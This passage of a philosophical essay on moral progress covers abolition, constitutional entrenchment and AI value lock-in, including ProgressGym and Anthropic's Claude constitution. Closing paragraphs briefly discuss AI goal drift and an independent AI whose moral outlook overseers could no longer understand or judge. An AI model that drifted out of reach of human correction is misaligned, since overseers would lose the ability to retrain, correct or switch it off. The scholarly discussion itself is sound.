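The trend depends on the period chosen. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, a character named Berenice points out that the West has spent about fifty years giving up colonies, but spent the previous five hundred acquiring them. By the same reasoning, Huemer in 1750 might have declared colonialism an objective moral truth. He might answer that Europeans took colonies out of greed rather than moral reflection. However, Spanish theologians formally debated the conquest of the Americas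 in 1550, and colonisation continued for centuries.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *Testing Moral Progress*. If people were learning rationally, he argues, their opinions should look like a random walk. Someone who knows that tomorrow she will think rain is likely should already think so. Likewise, a society that could foresee becoming more liberal should already have done so. Perfect learners would therefore not produce a long, predictable trend.

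But real learners are not perfect, even in physics. Robert Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Richard Feynman, later physicists' figures rose only gradually, because they looked for mistakes whenever a result was too far from Millikan's. They were learning the truth in small, predictable steps, which is how Huemer thinks reformers learn, so Hanson's objection doesn't refute him. The physicists could discover that they had been too timid by measuring the viscosity of air again, but moral reformers have nothing similar to measure.

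Hanson also notes that a nation's values correlate with its wealth, which suggests another cause for the trend. Hassan lists several more that need not involve good reasoning. Audiences defer to good-looking speakers. A community may want agreement for its own sake, just as a football team needs its players to wear the same colour but doesn't much care which. Danish rulers in the tenth century had good reasons to convert to Christianity besides the arguments for it, since conversion helped them stay independent of the Germans, and Christians were richer.

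Huemer replies to lists like this that if agreement in each country had its own local cause, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that so many countries moved the same way. Hassan answers that a single cause can work in many places without being a moral truth. In Friedrich Nietzsche's story, which Hassan gives as an example, the underlings in any society with masters resent their position and come to prize equality because it protects them. Since most people are not masters, equality becomes popular, and people then extend it from one dispute to another. Hassan offers this only as a possibility, but that is enough to support his demand for a detailed history. Hopster (2019) goes further in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, arguing that the record fits anti-realism better than realism.

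Countries may also come to agree for a simpler reason, which is that they copy one another and powerful countries impose their laws on weak ones. If Britain abolished slavery and then pressed its colonies and trading partners to do the same, those later abolitions are not independent evidence, unlike the results Jean Perrin got from different methods of counting molecules.

Huemer also says that anti-realists who would count moral disagreement as evidence against realism must count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan denies this, but Huemer is right as a matter of probability. Hassan can still say that the two pieces of evidence need not be equally strong. Suppose someone thinks realism and anti-realism equally likely. She thinks societies have a 90% chance of converging if realism is true, but still an 80% chance if it is false, because trade, conquest and imitation would bring them together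 anyway. If she then finds that societies diverge, her confidence in realism should fall from 50% to about 33%. If she finds that they converge, it should rise only to about 53%.

### What surveys of changing values measure

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues tested parts of this story in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), using 74 moral issues on which pollsters had questioned Americans over 44 years. For each issue, they measured which kinds of argument people thought could support each side. Arguments about harm and fairness matter to nearly everyone, while those about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. As the team therefore predicted, the polls showed that the side better supported by harm and fairness arguments gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and did so faster the greater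 its advantage.

A made-up example shows how such an advantage can shift opinion across a whole country. Suppose 10% of people support gay marriage. Each year, 3% of opponents hear an argument that wins them over, while 1% of supporters change their minds. Support rises to 12.6% after one year, then rises more and more slowly towards 75%, the level at which equal numbers of people switch in each direction. The trend has a clear direction and a stable end, and it comes entirely from which arguments people find persuasive.

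The study is good evidence that the changes in American opinion were not random, and it suggests that moral arguments contributed to them. But it measures which arguments persuade people, not which ones should. Someone who already thinks morality is mostly about harm and fairness will see the results as moral learning, while someone who thinks purity and loyalty matter just as much could conclude from the same results that Americans have forgotten half of morality.

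In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to examine whether national values had become more alike. Overall, they had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. In the early surveys, for instance, Australians were somewhat more likely than Pakistanis to say that children should learn obedience, but by the latest, Pakistanis were much more likely to say so. Countries of similar wealth tended to have similar values throughout, as Hanson would expect, and neighbouring countries became more alike.

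This is awkward for Huemer, who needs a trend that reaches nearly everyone. It doesn't refute him, though, because countries can move apart while all going the same way. If support for some right rises from 20% to 60% in one country and from 15% to 25% in another, the gap between them grows from 5 points to 35. That doesn't explain the results on obedience in Australia and Pakistan, where opinion moved in opposite directions. Still, forty years is a short time compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind. And the surveys record what people tell an interviewer about their values, not whether those values are correct. Countries could converge on a mistake, and when they diverge, as they did here, one group may be getting closer to the truth while the other is not.

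### The abolition of slavery in Britain

We can't learn much from surveys about why people in the past changed their minds, so we need to look at cases. Britain's abolition of slavery is among the best documented. A small committee, most of them Quakers, began to campaign against the slave trade in London in 1787. Five years later Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, and by then many families had stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but left slavery in place. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rebelled. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, and the authorities executed him and some 300 others. In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. It paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of what the government spent in a year. The slaves received nothing, and most had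 to go on working for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

Elizabeth Anderson discussed this history in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, arguing that people with power over others are badly placed to judge what they owe those people. They easily mistake what they want for what is right, and those below them can't safely tell them so. Harder reflection doesn't help a slaveholder much, because the same bias affects his reflections. Correction has to come from people who stop cooperating, through petitions, boycotts, escapes and revolts. On her account, this resistance both puts pressure on the masters and gives everyone, including them, evidence. Planters said that their slaves were content and unfit for freedom. Both claims were hard to believe once slaves had organised a strike across much of Jamaica to demand pay.

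Anderson also treats emancipation as an "experiment in living", a phrase she takes from John Stuart Mill. Many planters had predicted that freed slaves would massacre white people and refuse to work. No massacre followed, so anyone could see that the first prediction was wrong. But many freed people did leave the plantations to farm their own land, and Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply. Whether this confirmed the second prediction depended on whether one thought the purpose of their work was to produce sugar, as the planters who called them idle did, or saw farming for themselves as independence, as the farmers did.

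Some historians think economics explains abolition better. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Parliament acted when the sugar colonies were no longer profitable and British manufacturers wanted free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing in 1807, so Parliament banned a profitable trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost the country nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. If they are even roughly right, self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

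Self-interest and technology may sometimes change moral attitudes more than argument does. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many Northerners in the United States opposed slavery because they feared that rich slaveholders would buy up the best land. It also suggests that the contraceptive pill did more than any argument to liberalise attitudes to sex. It concludes that discovering the right moral view isn't enough. The British philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, wrote essays against punishing sodomy but never dared to publish them.

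A reader of the post replied that these examples show only that moral argument is not all-powerful. Economic conditions may limit which moral views people can afford to act on, while argument influences what they choose within those limits. That seems the best reading of the British case. Factories and newspapers enabled people in Manchester to organise petitions, and the rebellion made slavery more expensive to maintain, as Peter Railton's account of discontent predicts. Neither explains why so many people who had never met a slave signed the petitions.

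### Judging how a change came about

If Anderson is right, we can partly escape the circularity by asking whether people reached their verdict in a way that tends to correct mistakes, rather than whether they reached the verdict we prefer. We already know from other matters that an interested party is a poor judge and that people who hear only one side are often wrong.

By this standard, the defenders of American slavery did badly. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without considering them. The defenders relied on keeping people quiet even as abolitionists asked to be heard. Someone could notice this without first deciding whether slavery was wrong.

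The same standard can count against changes that educated people once called progress. In the early twentieth century, many American reformers wanted the state to sterilise people they considered "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court approved this in 1927, in the case of Carrie Buck, a young Virginian. The lawyer who was supposed to defend her had been on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Buck and others like her had almost no say, and a careful observer could have objected to that at the time.

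But people can go about a change fairly well and still get it wrong. The campaign to ban alcohol in the United States had a good deal in common with abolition. Its supporters petitioned for decades, and many of them were women who could describe what drunken husbands did to their families. The country adopted Prohibition in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Anderson could say that the experiment worked because it showed that the reform was a mistake. If so, we can't tell at the time of a reform whether it is progress, and may have to wait to see whether people who have lived with it want to keep it.

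A defender of slavery might also reject the standard by saying that slaves are not competent to judge how others should treat them. That is hard to maintain if he relies on their word about everything else on the plantation, such as whether a child is ill or where the cattle have strayed. Still, the idea that everyone affected deserves a hearing is partly moral, and modern liberals find it especially natural. So judging the manner of a change leaves the argument for progress partly circular, but less so, because we have to assume only something about bias and evidence that most slaveholders accepted in other parts of their lives.

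### Yardsticks and hidden losses

Another way to look for progress is to apply one yardstick to the whole of history. The most popular is the "expanding circle", a phrase the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in 1981. People first cared about their families and tribes, then about their nations and other races, and some now care about animals. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that this yardstick conflates who counts with how much they count, which he calls the width and the depth of the circle. In Singer's view, equal interests count equally whoever has them, so the circle has the same depth everywhere, like a cylinder. Most people's concern is more like a cone, because it weakens from their families out towards strangers and animals.

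Width and depth can change in opposite directions. Suppose a society gives citizens a weight of 1, foreigners 0.5 and animals 0, and later gives them 1, 0.3 and 0.05. Its circle is now wider because animals count for something, but foreigners count for less than before. Much progress has also been in depth. For example, men gave women's interests far too little weight, but hardly anyone ever treated women as if they had no moral standing at all.

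Ruiz adds that a wider circle is not always better, since people can extend concern to things that have no interests. Some progress has consisted in no longer condemning harmless acts, such as relationships between people of different races, or no longer putting animals on trial. Some of it lies in institutions, such as laws that protect whistleblowers so that employees don't have to be heroic to be honest. The expanding circle misses these kinds of progress unless its defenders stretch the metaphor until it is only another name for moral progress. Ruiz therefore prefers several measures of progress. Buchanan and Powell also think there are several irreducible kinds of progress, and they warn against treating any list of them as final, because people may still be wrong about what morality demands.

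Using several measures of moral progress requires choosing them and weighing gains on some against losses on others, and neither task is morally neutral. Federico Bina concludes that a theory of moral progress has to engage in ethics openly, and he bases his own on the value of agency. Jamieson (2002) shows in *Is There Progress in Morality?* how much depends on the choice of measures. He remarks that if equality were the only criterion, history might look like a long decline since people lived as hunter-gatherers.

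A yardstick can also mislead by leaving cases out. *Narrowing circle* suggests that the overall trend may look clear partly because people omit the cases where concern has shrunk. Many societies thought they had serious duties to dead ancestors, for example, and most Westerners now give them little thought. If we call that the loss of a superstition, as Ruiz is inclined to, we are again using our own opinions to decide which changes to count. The treatment of animals is harder to explain away, and a chart of attitudes to slavery, torture and women's rights would not show it. In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering living beings, and factory farms now raise and kill animals on a vast scale.

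Luck can hide losses too. One of Yudkowsky's readers cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures on the long decline of violent death. Another replies that the figures would look very different if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in nuclear war, as it might have. People in 1963 would have been no more or less moral in their attitudes, but the same yardstick would have given the opposite result. (A third reader objects that we know far more about recent near-disasters than about ancient ones, so counting them makes the present look worse than it should.)

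### Progress stories and empire

Amy Allen, an American philosopher, thinks stories of moral progress are dangerous as well as hard to prove. In *The End of Progress* (2016), she criticises the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth for treating the history of modern Europe as a process of learning, and for resting their moral standards partly on that history. If European ideas deserve trust because they came from a long process of learning, then societies with a different history seem to have learned less.

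Europeans often drew that conclusion. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it aims at their improvement. Europeans even used abolition to justify conquest. When European powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to settle their claims in Africa, they promised to help suppress slavery. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule in the Congo as a campaign against slave traders, and his agents then forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber.

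These abuses don't show that abolition wasn't progress. Leopold lied about what he was doing, and his lie worked only because people correctly thought that ending slavery was good. Another part of Allen's objection is harder to dismiss. If Anderson is right that power makes people overrate their own moral judgement, they are also likely to overrate how far they have advanced. Europeans who ranked the world's societies and put themselves first were judging their own case, much as the planters were. The objection also weakens Huemer's argument, because people in some of the countries that now share Europe's moral ideas first encountered those ideas when European soldiers arrived.

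Allen doesn't want to give up the idea of progress altogether. She distinguishes progress as a goal from progress as a fact about how the present came about. She also thinks we can judge, by standards we accept, that something specific has improved without claiming that history as a whole has advanced or that those standards are independent of history.

Other philosophers allow limited verdicts of this kind. Michele Moody-Adams holds that all moral progress is local. Jamieson points out that we can know that A is better than B without knowing how either compares with C. We can therefore say that a society made progress when it went from B to A, even if we can't rank every society that has ever existed. He thinks the meaning of progress along one dimension is reasonably clear, but he doubts that people who call the morality of fifth-century Athens "higher" than that of fifteenth-century Peru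 have explained what they mean.

Local verdicts are also less circular than global ones. Someone who ranks whole civilisations has to use a complete set of values, and it will probably be her own. But when we say that abolition made Jamaica better, we don't have to rely only on present opinion. Sharpe and the people who joined him thought so in 1831, and they knew more about slavery than we do. Their opinion won't change if our own values drift over the next sixteen generations. The planters disagreed, so we need a reason to trust one side over the other, and Anderson's account of bias supplies one. That account doesn't tell us how to rank Jamaica against Athens or Peru, but a local verdict doesn't require such a ranking.

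Even local claims of moral progress require some care about where the period they cover begins and ends. In one of Jamieson's examples, the world is getting much worse very quickly but improves slightly at one point, and things could not have become so bad without that improvement. He doubts that we would call the improvement progress, but a historian who looked only at that year would mistake it for progress.

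Jamieson also describes a change he lived through. At his school in Northern California in the early 1960s, a classmate was outraged by air pollution, a term most of the others had never heard. They thought they lived in paradise and had to strain to see the haze. With her help they gradually came to see it, then to think of it as bad, then as a harm to people, and finally as a moral problem. They could have confirmed the haze was there by looking at the hills, and a doctor could have tested whether it was damaging people's lungs. To see that harm as a moral problem, the class also had to decide that people should not have to put up with damage that others could prevent.

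## Whether to fix present values or leave them open to revision

People who write a constitution, or train a machine that millions will consult, have to decide how far to hold people in the future to what seems right now. Jamieson's classmates changed only their own minds about the haze, but this decision affects what others can do when they change their minds.

In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it while they are alive and the dead have no rights over it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after that time. He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, since factions and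 bribery could prevent people from using it. Madison thought the scheme impractical, and according to a Coursera course on the letter, most later commentators have agreed with him.

Madison also argued from principle, writing in a reply quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* that improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living", who benefit from them. If a bill of rights counts as such an improvement, later generations may owe something for it, but it is hard to see why that would oblige them to keep any mistakes it contains.

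The constitution the two men were discussing contained a grave mistake. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that rule until then. In 1861 Congress went further and proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it. If enough had, Congress would have had no lawful way to end slavery in the states, even if Americans had changed their minds about it.

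### Guarding against decay

Justice Antonin Scalia, who disliked the Supreme Court's appeals to "evolving standards of decency", defended entrenchment in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997). He argued that people adopt a bill of rights because they suspect that societies sometimes rot instead of maturing, so they protect certain rights from later majorities while they still value them. On this view, later generations can add protections beyond those in the constitution. A state that comes to think executions cruel, for example, can abolish them by an ordinary vote.

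The amendment of 1861 looks like a ceiling instead, since it would have stopped people from doing better. But slaveholders thought it protected their right to property, so they saw it as a floor. We can't tell which it was without already knowing whether people can be property.

The people who wrote Germany's Basic Law of 1949 had good reason to fear decay. In March 1933 the German parliament had voted, by the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Article 79(3) therefore forbids any amendment, however large the majority, that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states.

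The principles are general enough for people to keep arguing about what they require. In 1957 West Germany's constitutional court upheld a law that punished sex between men. Parliament repealed most of that law in 1969 and quashed the post-war convictions in 2017, without amending the article on dignity. Moody-Adams could say that Germans had come to better understand a concept they already had. But the entrenched principle did not keep men from being imprisoned in the meantime, and a later court could understand dignity less well.

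### What people would want if they knew more

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give some kinds of answers rather than others, often using people's judgements of the answers. Some researchers fear that this will preserve today's moral mistakes in the models, and through them in the people who consult them. They call this "value lock-in".

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way round the problem, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". He thought a very powerful AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in Delacroix, 2018, *Taking Turing by surprise?*). It should then act where those improved wishes agree, rather than follow its makers' opinions or people's present wishes.

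Suppose someone had built such a machine in China in 1800. If it had done what parents wanted, it would have helped them bind their daughters' feet. On Yudkowsky's proposal, it would calculate what a father would want if he knew that girls elsewhere married with natural feet and had sat through the bandaging. If nearly all parents' improved wishes turned against the practice, the machine would act on them. If their wishes still diverged, it would have nothing to act on. Requiring this agreement resembles counting a change as determinate progress only if it is a gain at every admissible weight.

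The proposal leaves room for moral progress without requiring the programmers to know where it leads. But it faces the problem Andy Egan raised for Simon Blackburn, since a machine that improved the French grandmother by her own standards might leave her still approving of the hangings.

The machine's answer would also be very hard to check. Nobody can question the better-informed parents, because they do not exist. If the machine calculated that people would, on reflection, approve of something that now horrifies them, the result might be a moral insight or the product of a fault. Jean Perrin could compare one count of molecules with another, but people would have only their own horror to compare with the machine's calculation.

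The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed having an AI look for moral rightness itself. If it concluded that there was probably no such thing, it could fall back on Yudkowsky's proposal or switch itself off. Delacroix objects that this treats ethics as a question with a final answer, whereas she thinks ethics is always a work in progress. She fears that people who leave the question to a machine will lose the ability to ask it. She compares this to unused muscles wasting away, which is an analogy rather than evidence. Her stronger point is that a machine that infers values from what people usually do would probably miss the significance of isolated acts of civil disobedience. In Jamaica before 1831, for example, its data would have shown many slaves cutting cane and very few refusing.

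### Nine centuries of text

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first attempt to test how well an AI can keep up with moral change. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and trained one small and one large language model on the text of each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. The researchers gave each model a long list of moral questions and turned its answers into 19 numbers, such as how strongly the answers favor avoiding deception over following other moral rules. Two models count as having similar values if their lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

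An AI then moves through the centuries one at a time. In the first task, it has to match the values of the current century, and in the second, it has to come close to the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI and the model of the people train on each other's answers, so an AI with old-fashioned values can hold the people back.

The simplest forecasting method continues a straight line. Suppose we score a preference for one of two answers as −1 and for the other as +1. If the eighteenth-century model scores −1 and the nineteenth-century model scores +1, the line reaches +3 in the twentieth century, so the method gives the second answer triple weight in training.

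On the forecasting task, however, the highest score, 31.7 out of 45, came from a method that made no forecast and kept retraining the AI on each century's preferences. We would expect a result like this if values drifted at random, since the best guess for a random walk's next position is its current one. We would also expect it if the historical models were too much alike, and on some groups of questions even models of distant centuries gave similar answers. The researchers call their results exploratory.

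The models are doubtful evidence about the past. They all began as versions of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text, and another modern model cleaned up the old documents and put them into modern English. When someone asked the large thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it called God the ultimate ruler, then added, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". That sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject. In addition, nearly all the documents are in English, so the results could at best describe a small part of the world.

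The main problem, which better models would not solve, is that the test counts closeness to the values of later centuries as progress. If somebody had built the same test in 1750, with texts up to that year, an AI might have scored well by approving of the slave trade. Rewarding an AI for being closer to later values assumes that later values are better, although Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress. The test can show whether a method would have kept up with a known change or slowed it down, but whether the change was an improvement is a separate moral question.

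The researchers also acknowledge that extending a trend cannot easily produce a new concept. A forecaster in 1960 might have predicted that people would object more strongly to coercion at work, but would not have arrived at the idea of sexual harassment that way. The researchers suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy, though people would need a way to judge that philosophy.

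### Opinions that come back

Qiu returned to the third task with He and other colleagues in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which describes a group of people trying to estimate some quantity. They all consult one chatbot, which learns from all of them. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence and passes it back to them.

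Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to produce this effect. The model leaves out fact-checking and other independent evidence, which work against it. The model also assumes there is a true value to find, so a moral realist can apply it to ethics directly, while an expressivist could say only that people's attitudes harden without anyone gaining a new reason.

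To look for the effect in real life, the team studied messages from 167,062 people who used a site offering access to ChatGPT. Over the year, the moral, political and religious ideas in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, but those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. When the site switched to newer versions, variety tended to fall faster. The team doesn't know why and calls the evidence preliminary. Less variety is not always bad, since British opinion also became less varied when most people turned against slavery.

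Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work out how much personal AI assistants could slow moral change. In their model, an assistant pulls its user towards the values the user used to hold. The speed at which society's norms change is

v = v₀ / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

Here v₀ is the speed at which norms would change under outside pressures such as new technology, κ is how quickly institutions follow opinion, and w is how quickly people learn from their circumstances. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If κ and w are equal, norms change at half of v₀ when the assistant exerts no pull. If α is also four times λ, they change at a sixth of v₀, a third as fast.

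In the model, the right values to adopt are whichever ones suit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues admit that it cannot distinguish useful from harmful change, and that holding people to their old values might sometimes protect human rights. By the model's arithmetic, an assistant that slowed the growth of anti-slavery opinion in the 1780s would also have slowed the spread of Nazi opinion in the 1930s.

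### Revision and drift

An AI's values may also change without anyone deciding that they should. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this "goal drift" and compares it to how people gain and lose goals during their lives. In a deliberate revision, by contrast, someone proposes a change and gives a reason for it, and others can examine the reason and reverse the change if it was bad.

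It is hard to tell whether people's moral views have improved just by watching them change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people who made moral choices in several sessions, some of whom relied on fewer considerations over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them or stopped reading carefully. An AI trained on their later answers would learn their considered views in the first case and their shortcuts in the second.

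In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models that is meant to allow revision without drift. In a passage that Tomašev and colleagues quote, Anthropic writes that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility suited to open empirical ones, and to use something like reflective equilibrium. But the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour. If Claude reaches a conclusion that conflicts seriously with widely shared values, it is supposed to suspect its reasoning.

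This is a sensible precaution with a machine whose reasoning people can't fully check, but it has a drawback. An early opponent of slavery who followed the same advice in 1700 would have distrusted her own argument. She could still have argued her case openly, so the drawback is smaller than if the document had also fixed what she should believe.

### What each view recommends

Moral naturalists such as Boyd have reason to leave most values open to revision, just as it would have been a mistake to fix chemical theory as it stood in 1750. They would mainly want to protect people's ability to find out how a practice affects those who live under it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if moral realism is true, giving an AI the right values is an estimation problem, but that realism provides no method for inferring those values from people's behaviour. Boyd could suggest research on human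 needs as a method, though that would not settle whose needs count.

Moody-Adams's account supports something like the German solution, which fixes a concept such as dignity and leaves its interpretation open. Nagel would have a further reason to distrust any closed list of rights, because he thinks some moral truths are not yet accessible to us. He could still support entrenching a ban on slavery, because he thinks slavery was always wrong.

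For Kitcher, the procedure matters most. He would want everyone affected to have a say, which rules out leaving an AI's values to the company that trains it. Future people can't take part, so the next best thing is to leave them able to undo what we decide. Kitcher does allow someone deciding alone to imagine the conversation with those affected. Yudkowsky's machine would do something similar on a vast scale, but the people it imagined could not tell it when it had misunderstood them.

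Someone who thinks morals change without anyone learning anything has no reason to expect later generations to know better. If he hates torture, he has a reason to entrench the ban on it now. But an admirer of torture could entrench permission for it for the same reason. Blackburn can be more selective, welcoming changes that come from better information or wider sympathy and guarding against those that come from propaganda or fatigue.

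Indeterminacy gives everyone a reason not to fix too much. In the example of the villages and cities, a constitution that fixed the weight of freedom at 0.7 would forbid the move from B to C, although C is not determinately worse than B. But if the citizens fixed nothing, they might drift from A through B to D, which is determinately worse than A. They could instead entrench a rule against ending up anywhere worse than A at every admissible weight. That rule would exclude D and allow C without settling how much freedom matters.

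Most of these views also support protecting the ways people object to mistakes and correct them, such as free speech, elections and the power to retrain a machine or switch it off. These protections work badly when the people who suffer from a mistake can't use them. The United States had elections from the start and a constitutional guarantee of free speech from 1791, but slavery lasted until 1865.

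They also work badly if people can't understand what they are supposed to correct. Delacroix expects an independent AI's moral outlook to move so far from ours that we could no longer understand it. People might still be able to switch the AI off, but they would not know whether it had gone wrong or had noticed something they had missed.
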